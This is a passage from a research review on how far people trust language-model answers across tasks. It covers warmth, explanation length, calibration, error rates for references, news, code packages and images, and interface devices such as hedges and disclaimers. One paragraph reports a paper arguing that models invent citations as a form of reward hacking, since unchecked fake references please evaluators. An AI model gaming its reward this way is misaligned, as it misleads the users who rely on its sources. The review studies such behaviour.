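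The result is weaker than that conclusion suggests. When the chatbot was right, the same calculation gives about 66%, almost the same figure, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .057). Warmth may simply make people agree with the chatbot more, whether it is right or wrong. Participants with the warm version were not significantly less accurate on questions the chatbot got wrong. The contrast between the two chatbots was also modest, because participants rated even the neutral one as fairly warm (4.8 out of 7, against 5.7 for the warm one).

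Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, found a clearer effect on belief. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, which then gave them all false information, in a more conversational style for some than for others. People found the information more credible when the style was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the conversational style suppressing the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports that one of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

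The experiment also varied whether participants got a warning or a way to verify the information. Some saw an icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to verify it before continuing, some could choose whether to click, and some had neither the icon nor the button. McVerry reports that nearly half of those with a choice verified. Trust fell only among those who clicked, and the warning icon alone made no difference. Some of that fall may reflect who clicked, since sceptical people are probably more likely to verify.

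This experiment measured trust through credibility ratings, and nobody had to act on the advice. All the information was false, so the results can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling good advice from bad or just more willing to believe either.

What people believe a model is may have little effect on what they do with its answers. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, showed people a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or showed them no video. In the first experiment, with 470 people, those who saw the companion video credited models with more mental capacities, such as having intentions. The finding was repeated nine months later with another 604 people, who also answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious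 model called Theta.

The videos made almost no difference to how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The figures were 76.6% after the companion video, 75.1% after the machine video, 74.4% after the tool video and 75.8% with no video. This counts against the strong form of the view, in which any human touch leads people to rely more on a model.

The content of the answer mattered much more. Some of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, for example by stating that divers can visit a sunken city and then that the authorities have banned diving there. People agreed with 85% of the consistent answers and 62% of the inconsistent ones. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with 57% of the inconsistent answers, so Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of models as machines may help people stay alert. Noticing a contradiction is a sensible way to judge an answer, but it didn't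 help people tell right from wrong here, because the experimenters had made right and wrong answers equally likely to contain one.

### Longer answers and the two gaps

Length can also make an answer more persuasive without making it more accurate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied its effect by comparing people's confidence in a model's answers with the probability the model assigned to them, which users normally don't see. In the first part of the study, 122 people read the model's ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The study appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence (UC Irvine, 2025).

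The calibration gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy and how well people's confidence does. To measure the mismatch, the researchers sorted answers into groups by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. If group m contains nₘ of the N answers, the calibration error is

**Σ (nₘ / N) · |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|**

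Suppose a person is 90% confident in 50 answers, of which 60% are right, and 60% confident in another 50, of which 50% are right. The error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.2. For all three models in the study, the error was much larger for people's confidence than for the model's, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because people were overconfident.

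The discrimination gap concerns whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Good calibration does not guarantee this. Someone who is 60% confident in every answer from a model that is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but has no idea which answers to reject. Steyvers and colleagues measured discrimination by AUC, for which guessing scores 0.5:

| Model and type of question | Model's confidence | People's confidence |
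|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

The models' internal confidence thus contained useful information that their explanations did not pass on.

In the second part, another 179 people saw explanations of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations were typically 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third version gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Across the three models, the average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly did little better than the rest. For GPT-3.5, their AUC was 0.600, compared with 0.579 for the others, with no good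 evidence of a real difference.

The calibration gap is probably smaller in ordinary use. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models answered with low confidence, so the answers were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Anyone who expected a chatbot to be as accurate as usual would have looked overconfident. The discrimination gap is less open to this objection, because AUC depends only on whether right answers get more confidence than wrong ones.

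Letting an explanation persuade them was also a reasonable policy for these participants. On the multiple-choice questions, which they also answered themselves, they went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

### The same people on different tasks

None of these experiments can show that the task matters less than the person or the wording, because each used only one kind of task. Yazan and colleagues found almost no variation between questions, but all six were obscure factual questions of similar importance. The same participants may look up every fact a model gives them but never check a slogan it writes.

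Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, gave the same 77 people three tasks. The participants ranked items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had instructed the model, GPT-4, to make plausible mistakes and to defend them if anyone objected. In the summary, for example, it replaced "particulates" with "cells" in a statement about what sneezing flushes out. The researchers measured overreliance in the summary and the trip plan as the share of planted errors left in the finished work, and in the ranking as how much worse people did with the model than without it.

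A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. The researchers used software to group similar stretches of activity, and looked for groups that went with unusually high or low overreliance:

| Task | Heavy reliance | Light reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking survival items | Going back to the model for each item, or pausing to question its answer and then accepting it | Reading the model's answer, then ranking the items without returning to it |
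| Summarising an article | Scrolling quickly and pasting long blocks of text | Reading the task first, then editing particular words |
| Planning a trip | Pasting five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Reading the task first, pasting less and sometimes editing the result |

Questioning the model did not protect participants when its replies defended its mistakes. One heavy user disagreed with the model's ranking and argued against it, but ended up accepting it. However, some of the patterns come from very few people, and the one about pauses before questioning comes from only nine. Participants also had 15 minutes for each task and were told to use the model, so some of the pasting may have been a sensible way to finish on time.

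The signs of heavy reliance differed from task to task, which is some evidence that the task shapes how people use a model. But the researchers analysed each task separately, so we can't tell whether the same people relied heavily on the model for all three. One participant they quote (2056) was a heavy user for both the ranking and the summary. Another (2148) kept most of the model's ranking but was a light user for the summary, which they corrected from their own understanding of the article.

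### How to divide the variation

Liu and colleagues call for experiments that vary the task, the model and the user. An experiment to test whether the person and the wording matter more than the task would need to vary all three together. Each participant might get a model's help with six tasks, such as slogans, factual questions, references, calculations, summaries and short programs. For each task, half of the answers would be warm and half plain, with the same content and about the same length. Each participant would see 48 answers, four for each combination of task and wording. One in every four would contain a planted fault, such as a slogan that another company already uses.

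The researchers would measure trust before the first answer, to avoid the problem in *The Decision to Verify*. They would record all checking, including code tests and searches in other windows, and pay participants for correct work. Spreading the answers over two sessions a week apart would help separate lasting habits from temporary effects such as tiredness. In extra rounds, participants could choose between using the model and doing the task by hand, which would show which tasks they withhold from the model.

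The variation in checking could then be divided into parts:

**V(total) = V(person) + V(task) + V(wording) + V(person × task) + V(person × wording) + V(task × wording) + V(rest)**

V(person) is large if some people check much more than others across all tasks, and V(task) is large if people in general check some tasks much more than others. V(person × task) is large if people differ in which tasks they check, and it is easy to overlook. Imagine a programmer, who can judge a short program by reading it, and a historian, who knows the books in her field. They investigate the model's answers at these (invented) rates:

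| | Short programs | References | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Historian | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both people have the same average, and so do both tasks, so V(person) and V(task) are zero. Yet each person follows a clear and sensible rule about tasks. All of the variation is in V(person × task). The developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues may each have had their own rule too.

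The choice of tasks also affects the result. If people check the answers on one task 40% of the time and on another 50%, the variance between the two tasks is 0.05² = 0.0025. If the rates are 10% and 80%, the variance is 0.35² = 0.1225, which is 49 times as large. An experimenter could therefore make the task look trivial or decisive by choosing similar or very different tasks, and could do the same with wording. A fair test would draw its tasks from requests people actually make and its wordings from answers current chatbots give.

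Large values of V(person) and V(wording), with small values of V(task) and V(person × task), would strongly support this view. If the two task terms were large instead, the results would favour the other two accounts. To tell those two apart, the researchers would need to test whether people checked more when the stakes and the model's real error rates were higher, or only when the task looked harder.

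## Do the trusted tasks have lower error rates?

The three accounts of how people divide tasks differ on how well people's beliefs should match a model's real error rates. If people sort tasks sensibly, they should have at least a rough idea of which ones a model gets wrong. If they judge a model as they would a person, their beliefs should be least accurate for tasks that are hard for people but easy for models, or the reverse. If trust depends more on the user and the wording than on the task, people should trust a model about equally for every task, whatever its error rates.

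Error rates come from separate tests that used different models, questions and definitions of error. A rate of 5% on one test and 35% on another therefore doesn't show that one task is seven times as error-prone as the other.

### Facts from memory and facts from a search

A chatbot can answer a factual question from memory, meaning from what the model absorbed in training, or it can search the web first. News shows how much this matters, because a model can't have absorbed events that happened after its training ended. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. Their 2,100 questions, each with five possible answers, covered that day's BBC News stories in six languages. With search switched on, the chatbots scored as follows:

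| Chatbot | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini (older and smaller) | 69.0% |

In a separate test of the effect of search, accuracy was 89–97% with it and only 51–61% without it.

Real users don't usually supply five possible answers. When the researchers asked one day's questions both ways, the error rate across the six chatbots more than doubled, from 13.1% with the options to about 29% without them.

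The search caused 71.5% of the errors, either by finding nothing useful or by finding a page on the right subject with different details. For example, a BBC Hindi article put Indian sailors at 7% of the world's merchant mariners, while English-language pages gave 10–12%, and chatbots answered from the English pages. A user who follows the link in such an answer will find a real page that agrees with it, so a quick check won't catch the mistake.

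Another study of news answers found much worse results. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, published by DW, one of the 22 public broadcasters that took part, reports that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of cases. EBU (2025), the release from the study's coordinator, the European Broadcasting Union, reports that 20% of answers had major accuracy problems. The 20% figure is the better error rate, because the 45% seems to include faults such as poor sourcing, which was the main reason 76% of Gemini's answers had significant problems. The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's own results, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in its earlier study to 37% in this one.

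When a model answers factual questions from memory, its error rate depends on whether it declines the ones it lacks the knowledge to answer. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) calculated how often models gave a wrong answer to such questions instead of declining. The rate was 98–99% for GPT-4.1, 11% on average for Claude models, and only 3–4% for the small GPT-5 models.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. The first gives wrong answers to 98% of the 40 it doesn't know, which makes about 39 errors. The second gives wrong answers to only 10% of them, which makes 4 errors, and leaves the other 36 unanswered. Both models have the same accuracy, but the second model's answers need far less checking.

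Factual questions are also too broad a category to have one error rate. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested recall of scholarly references and found that models remember more as they get larger and as a topic appears more often in their training data. The smallest models mostly make things up, while larger ones can recall rarer topics. A person who trusts a model on a famous battle but not on a village council is therefore making a sensible distinction.

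### References

Respondents to the Edinburgh survey trusted language models least with references, and recent tests support that distrust when a model works from memory. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it without searching. They ran the test in April and July 2026, and searched four indexes of published research for each title the models supplied.

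The five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their references and got every detail right in 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 did best of all 26 models, with every detail right in 54.6% of its responses, followed by GPT-5.5 at 48.1%. Any real paper counted as a success in these figures, even if it didn't support the passage, so the share of usable references was probably lower.

Even references to real papers often had errors that a quick check would miss. Across all 26 models, when the title was real and the identifier led to the right paper, the journal was correct 97.1% of the time, but the author list was correct only 51.7% of the time. Typically the model named the first author correctly and invented the others. Someone who searches for the title will find the paper and may not check the authors.

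A model's error rate depends on whether refusals are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses and made one up in 10.2%, the lowest rate of any model. But 21.3% of the references it did give were made up. A user about to ask for a reference therefore has a 10.2% risk of getting a made-up one, but once the model has given a reference, the risk that it is made up is 21.3%.

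Smaller models, which people may use because they are cheap or free, can do worse. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) tested ten models in four fields and found that GPT-5-mini made up 11.4% of its references and Claude Haiku 4.5 56.8%. Every model did worse when asked for recent work than when asked for classic work. The automatic matching counted some real references as invented, missing 8 real ones in a sample of 75. When the models were given the same topics but not asked for references, none of their 3,030 answers contained one.

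In at least one field, the best models have almost stopped inventing sources. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 33 models on questions about Thai law. Answering from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections of legislation and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Argon one of 3,692. If the citations are independent, we can be 95% confident that Fable 5.1's true rate of invented citations is below about 0.05%.

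This result doesn't carry over to biomedical papers. Legislation is a fixed list of numbered sections, while the research literature contains millions of papers, many of which a model will rarely have seen mentioned. The models were also newer than those Topaz and colleagues tested, which may explain some of the difference. And a section can exist but be the wrong one for the question.

Search changes the kind of error models make. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested 168,021 web links that three models gave in answer to experts' questions. The share that didn't open was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of these pages had once existed and some probably never had. In a second set of answers, from ten mostly older models, between 3% and 13% of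 links pointed to pages that had probably never existed.

Even at these rates, an answer with dozens of links can include several that don't open. GPT-5.1 gave 46.4 links per question, so its average answer had about four dead ones (46.4 × 0.085). Gemini gave 10.7, and fewer than half of its answers could have had a dead link. The test didn't check whether the pages that opened supported the claims.

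If a user supplies the sources, models rarely invent others. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), models chose which of 30 supplied papers to cite. For each model, at most 1.2% of citations didn't match a supplied paper.

### Summaries, code and health questions

Summaries were the most trusted task in Edinburgh, but their error rate is hard to determine. The news test offers indirect evidence, since Suzgun and colleagues attributed errors in only 49 of 12,600 answers (0.4%) to a chatbot finding the right source and misreading it. Models are evidently good at taking one fact from a page. Summarizing requires more, because a summary can leave out the main point or drop a qualification without containing a false sentence.

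The error rate also depends on whether we count statements or whole summaries. If 1% of statements are wrong and errors are independent, a 20-statement summary has an 18% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰).

In coding, one well-measured error is naming a package that doesn't exist. A package is ready-made code that programmers download and build into their own. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages named by five recent models were invented. A programmer will usually notice when the download fails, but it will succeed if an attacker has already published harmful code under the invented name.

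Inventing packages is only one kind of mistake, and its rate is weak evidence of how often a model's code does the wrong thing. A programmer who asks for a short function that uses no packages won't encounter it. As with references, refusals affect the rate. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented packages among those it named, but the lowest share of responses containing one, partly because it refused 31.5% of requests.

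Error rates for health advice are even harder to judge, because the recent figures concern sources more than advice. Rao and colleagues found that healthcare was among the worst fields for links. In their test, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's healthcare links didn't open, compared with 4.0% of its mathematics links. The healthcare figure was 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures don't show how often a patient should believe a chatbot about a symptom, because its advice can be good or dangerous whether or not the links work.

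### Sums and other easy questions

Models can now do extremely hard mathematics, including work on a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. But users mostly want to split a bill or work out a percentage, and a model that can do hard mathematics won't necessarily get these right.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. (This is not the Kelly who ran the earlier trivia experiments.) The questions come in groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. One question asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

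The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a group, they averaged only 86%. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, at 92.4%. One of the weaker models scored 18.6%.

Repetition alone could account for most of the fall from about 97% to 86%, since a model with an independent 97% chance on each of four questions will get all four right only 89% of the time. The 97% figure is the relevant one for a person with one question, but the 86% figure matters more to someone who gives a model the same kind of job every week. It also matters to anyone learning what a model can do, because success on one question doesn't guarantee success on an almost identical one.

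These rates probably overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general. At least one of five models had to answer each original question wrong in May and June 2026, and reviewers kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. A random set of easy questions would include many that no current model gets wrong.

Only 12 of the 544 questions are about basic arithmetic, too few for a useful error rate. But visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The five best models got 2–4% of answers wrong. If the same share of their errors came from visual perception, other mistakes, including those in arithmetic, logic and following instructions, affected only about 0.5–1.1% of their answers. This is low for a set of questions chosen because models had failed them.

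### Reading images

Models now differ most clearly from people on tasks involving images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) gave six leading models 85 visual puzzles, such as counting the faces inside a boundary or the separate regions in a drawing. Three human participants averaged 96.1%, while the best model, GPT-5.5, solved nine puzzles (10.6%) and Claude Fable 5 solved three.

One model's 97% on one test is compatible with another model's 11% on a second, because the second test consists of puzzles that require looking carefully around an image many times. Translating a photographed menu is a much simpler task. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which covers a wider range with 2,876 questions, also reports consistent weaknesses on visual tasks that people find easy. According to Kelly and colleagues, extra reasoning helps less with visual tasks than with text.

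Asking again may not reveal the mistake either. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives an example in which models were asked whether two more white books would fit on the library shelves in a photograph. The existing gaps had room for them, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered no on all three attempts. Elorian chose this example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how common such failures are. But a user who asked one of these models three times, or asked all three, would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

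### Ideas

Idea generation has no simple error rate, because a slogan can't be wrong in the way a date can. Researchers instead assess how good the ideas are and how much they differ from one another.

Models do well on quality, judging by the experiment with consultants and the newer review by Vaccaro and colleagues, but the work people produce with them is less varied. Dell'Acqua and colleagues also found that the consultants' ideas were more alike when they had used GPT-4. Doshi and Hauser found the same in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024). In their experiment, some people could get ideas from GPT-4 before writing a very short story. Readers judged the stories written with its help more creative, especially those by less creative writers, but the stories resembled each other more.

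An individual user can't see when a model gives other people the same answer. Suppose 100 cafés each ask a chatbot for a slogan, and it produces its most common one a fifth of the time. About 20 cafés will get the same slogan, and all 20 owners may reasonably rate it 8 out of 10. This repetition matters a lot for a brand name but hardly at all for a birthday message.

The references that models suggest are similarly narrow. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* presents evidence that different language models favour the same papers. Naser found that they favoured open-access and heavily cited work from a small group of publishers. The real papers that GPT-5-mini named had typically been cited more than 1,000 times. Someone who uses a model to find reading on a subject may therefore get accurate references but miss most of what is worth reading.

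### Trust beside error

The table compares the Edinburgh students' trust ratings with the newest evidence. The students didn't rate news, health questions or reading images, and the survey didn't distinguish between answers a model gives from memory and answers it gives using search.

| Task | Mean trust (out of 5) | Evidence on errors | Are people right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 | No direct rate; chatbots rarely misread a source they have found | Cannot be told |
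| Coding | 3.01 | 3.6–5.0% of named packages don't exist | About right for code that users test |
| Information, with search | 2.86 | 4–15% wrong for five leading chatbots when given options; about 29% for six chatbots without options | About right |
| Information, from memory | 2.86 | Varies greatly with the model and the topic | Cannot be told |
| Idea generation | 2.73 | No plain error rate; good quality, little variety | Cannot be told |
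| Problem-solving, including arithmetic | 2.52 | Few errors on easy questions in text | Probably too wary of simple sums |
| References, from memory | 2.19 | 35.3% made up by models released in 2026 | About right |
| References, with search | 2.19 | 4–9% of links don't open | Probably too wary about whether sources exist |
| News | Not rated | 20% of answers had major accuracy problems in 2025 | About right |
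| Health questions | Not rated | Up to 17% of links don't open; no rate for advice | Cannot be told |
| Reading images | Not rated | From a few per cent to about 90%, depending on the test | Cannot be told, but probably too trusting |

These verdicts are judgements, because a trust rating of 3.05 doesn't mean people expect the model to be right 61% of the time. The verdict for information with search is "about right" because trust is middling and most of the frequent users Pyae surveyed said they always check facts. The verdict for news is based on how few chatbot users get news that way, and on surveys cited by Suzgun and colleagues in which about half of those who do say they have seen information they thought was inaccurate. The verdict for images is a prediction, based on people's tendency to expect that tasks they find easy will also be easy for a model.

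The evidence is mixed for all three accounts. People are most wary of references, and models working from memory make up a great many of them, which fits the view that people sort tasks sensibly. People also distrust models with simple sums, which fits the view that they misjudge where models fail. The third account gets some support too, because average trust varies by less than one point between tasks while error rates range from almost zero to more than a third. People may be adjusting their trust in the right direction, but by far too little.

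### Reputations that outlast their cause

Ishaan, the Edinburgh student put off by invented references, drew a fair conclusion from the model he had. Error rates were high in early tests, such as a 2023 study cited by Naser in which GPT-3.5 made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 made up 18%.

The apparent lack of progress between those results and the 35.3% that Topaz and colleagues found in 2026 may reflect a difference in tasks, because the earlier study asked for short literature reviews on 42 topics, which let the models pick well-known papers. Comparing successive models on the same test is fairer, and those results are mixed, so people have little reason to trust a model's references just because it is newer. In Naser's data, the rate of invented references fell from 45.3% for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% for Haiku 4.5.

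*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) offers a reason why models might keep inventing references. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that evaluators prefer, and an invented reference looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't check it. If this is right, greater knowledge won't be enough to solve the problem. Search may not be enough either. The paper notes that commercial legal research tools, which look up cases before answering, still had reported rates of 17–33%.

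Distrust of references is therefore still justified for models without search, especially small ones. When a model has search, only a small minority of its links point to sources that don't exist, and users would do better to worry about whether the page supports the claim.

Distrust of language models' arithmetic is probably out of date, although the evidence for this is thinner. Early chatbots often got sums wrong, and respondents to Pyae's survey still gave mathematical errors as one of their most common reasons for doubt. Today's best models make few mistakes on easy text questions, even those that researchers chose because they were difficult for models. People who use older or smaller models may still have good reason to check the answers.

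Some problems have not improved. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, the best of the five recent models invented 3.63% of the packages it named, compared with 3.59% for the best model of 2024.

A bad reputation can also persist because people who stop using a model for a task no longer see how well it does. Someone who gave up asking for references in 2023 has no reason to change their mind unless they hear otherwise from a friend or the news. A person who trusts a model too much, however, will eventually run into some of its errors. We should therefore expect excessive caution to last longer than excessive trust, except where errors are hard to notice.

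### How to measure a match

To find out whether trust matches error rates, researchers need both on the same scale. They could ask people how many answers out of 100 they expect a model to get right on each task, then measure how many it does get right. Here are invented results for one person:

| Task | Expected to be right | Actually right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90 | 85 | +5 |
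| Short programs | 80 | 95 | −15 |
| Obscure facts | 70 | 60 | +10 |
| Arithmetic | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| References | 50 | 55 | −5 |
| Average | 70 | 77 | −7 |

On average, this person's expectations are 7 points too low. That figure understates how wrong they are because their overestimates and underestimates partly cancel out. The average difference, ignoring sign, is 13 points.

Neither figure shows whether the person has the tasks in the right order. For that we can use a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if they are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. The person ranks the tasks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, but by actual accuracy they rank 3, 1, 4, 2, 5. If d is the difference between a task's two ranks and n is the number of tasks, the correlation is

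**1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))**

The squared differences are 4, 1, 1, 4 and 0, which add up to 10. The correlation is therefore 1 − 60/120 = 0.5, so the person has the order partly right.

These measures are worth separating because they call for different remedies. Suppose we tell the person that the model is better than they think, and they raise every estimate by 7 points. Their average estimate is now exactly right, but the rank correlation is still 0.5, and the average difference ignoring signs has only fallen from 13 to 12.4. To improve those two measures, the person needs to learn about the model's accuracy at arithmetic in particular.

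Five tasks are also too few to prove much. Someone who ranked them at random would get a correlation of 0.5 or better 22.5% of the time (27 of the 120 possible orders). A study would need more tasks, or many people, to distinguish knowledge from luck.

Some mistaken beliefs make no difference to what people do. If this person checks any task on which they expect fewer than 75 right answers in 100, they will check facts, arithmetic and references. If they knew the true rates, they would stop checking arithmetic and change nothing else. Their 10-point error about facts doesn't affect whether they check them, because the true rate is also below 75. In practice the threshold would differ between tasks.

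### Why test questions differ from users' questions

Test questions need clear answers, and researchers often choose ones that current models get wrong, whereas users ask questions that are vague, personal or based on a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues tested mistaken questions by changing a detail in news questions so that each assumed something false. Chatbots that had scored 88–96% on the ordinary questions scored 19–70% on the altered ones, and the chatbot that accepted the false detail most often did so 64% of the time.

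Even a few questions with false premises can raise the error rate a lot. If a chatbot gets 95% of sound questions right but only 40% of those with a false premise, and one question in ten has a false premise, its overall error rate rises from 5% to 10.5%. People who know little about a subject are probably more likely to ask such questions, and they are also less able to spot errors in the answers.

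Other differences make error rates higher in tests than in everyday use. Topaz and colleagues switched search off, but many people now use chatbots that search. People can also rephrase a question, supply a document or stop using a model for tasks it does badly, so their requests may suit it better than those a researcher selects.

To settle whether people trust the right tasks, researchers would have to measure beliefs and errors on the same requests. They could recruit members of the public who agree to share their chatbot requests for several weeks. For some requests, each person would estimate the chance that the answer will be right before seeing it. Experts who don't know the estimate would then grade the answer, and software would record whether the person checked it and used it.

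The researchers would also need the tasks people didn't give the model. Participants could record the tasks they chose to do without it, and the researchers could give those to the same model afterwards. Without this step, the study would find overreliance but miss much of the underreliance, because it would have no model answers to grade for those tasks.

Such a study would be large. If the true error rate on a task is 5%, estimating it to within 2 percentage points takes about 456 graded answers, or roughly 4,100 for nine kinds of task. Rarer errors and finer distinctions, such as between common and obscure facts, would require more answers. The grading would also have to be quick, because a result that arrives two years later describes a model that few people still use.

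## Interfaces that mark individual answers

A user who knows a model's error rate on a task still doesn't know which answers are wrong. If 5% of the dates a chatbot supplies are wrong, a person looking at one date needs some way to tell whether it is one of them. Designers have tried adding something to the answer itself, such as a disclaimer, a phrase of doubt, coloured words, a confidence score, an explanation or a link to a source. Any of these could help by giving the user information about that particular answer or by prompting them to check it.

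A trial has to report separately how often people accept right answers and wrong answers. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether the interface helps people distinguish the two or just makes them more sceptical.

### Phrases of doubt

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictitious AI search engine, which got four of the eight right. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but". Everyone could also search the web.

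People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% of those who saw the same answers without hedges. The impersonal wording produced a smaller improvement, to 67.9%, which was not statistically significant. (People with no AI did best, at 74.2%, but the AI they went without was wrong half the time.)

The table compares hedged and plain answers within each group:

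| Group and wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| First-person group, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal group, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

Both kinds of hedge lowered acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones. This is surprising because the researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge gave no information about whether the answer was right. The most likely explanation is that hedges led people to check the answers. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of plain ones. People who check an answer will usually keep it if it is right but may reject it if it is wrong. The comparison of right and wrong answers was exploratory, so it is weaker evidence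 than the overall result.

A real chatbot could do better than this by hedging mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues found that models' internal confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better than their users do. But people who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system in future (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 without hedges), and people who stop using a model also lose the benefit of its right answers.

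### A disclaimer, coloured words and a withheld answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three interventions on two tasks. Their 400 participants answered reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a photographed jar. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers controlled whether the advice was good or bad, and on the LSAT questions it was right about half the time.

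One group saw ordinary advice. A second saw advice that ended with a fixed disclaimer reminding them to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem. A third saw advice with uncertainty highlighting, which showed a word in red if the model had given it a probability below about 37% and in pink if the probability was between 37% and 61%. The last group got an implicit answer. They saw an argument for one of the options without being told which, or a calculation for the jar with the last step missing, so they had to work out the recommendation themselves.

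The table covers only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice, since otherwise there was nothing to decide. For the jar, advice counts as good if it would have improved the participant's estimate, and as accepted if the participant moved their estimate towards it at all.

| Device | Law: right advice accepted | Law: wrong advice accepted | Jar: good advice accepted | Jar: bad advice accepted |
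|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the law questions, the disclaimer, the highlighting and the implicit answer each reduced overreliance, by 12 to 19 percentage points. Highlighting and the implicit answer also seemed to make people less likely to accept right advice, although those decreases were not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer clearly improved appropriate reliance. With it, people were 1.62 times as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice, compared with 1.17 times without it (p = .04).

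That is a good result for a single sentence, but it may be luck. With three devices and two tasks, at least one comparison would reach the usual .05 threshold about a quarter of the time even if no device worked. Participants' final accuracy on the law questions also did not differ significantly between the groups.

None of the devices improved appropriate reliance on the jar task. The implicit answer made people ignore both good and bad advice, probably because many didn't bother to finish the sum. But when acceptance was defined more strictly, as adopting almost the whole of the suggested number, highlighting cut the use of good advice from 47% to 30%, and the disclaimer cut the use of bad advice from 32% to 21%.

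On the law questions, people's confidence rose more after bad decisions (following wrong advice or ignoring right advice) than after good ones (p = .02). When the groups were analysed separately, this difference was significant only in the group shown highlighting. People who accepted advice with a disclaimer, however, gained less confidence when the advice was wrong.

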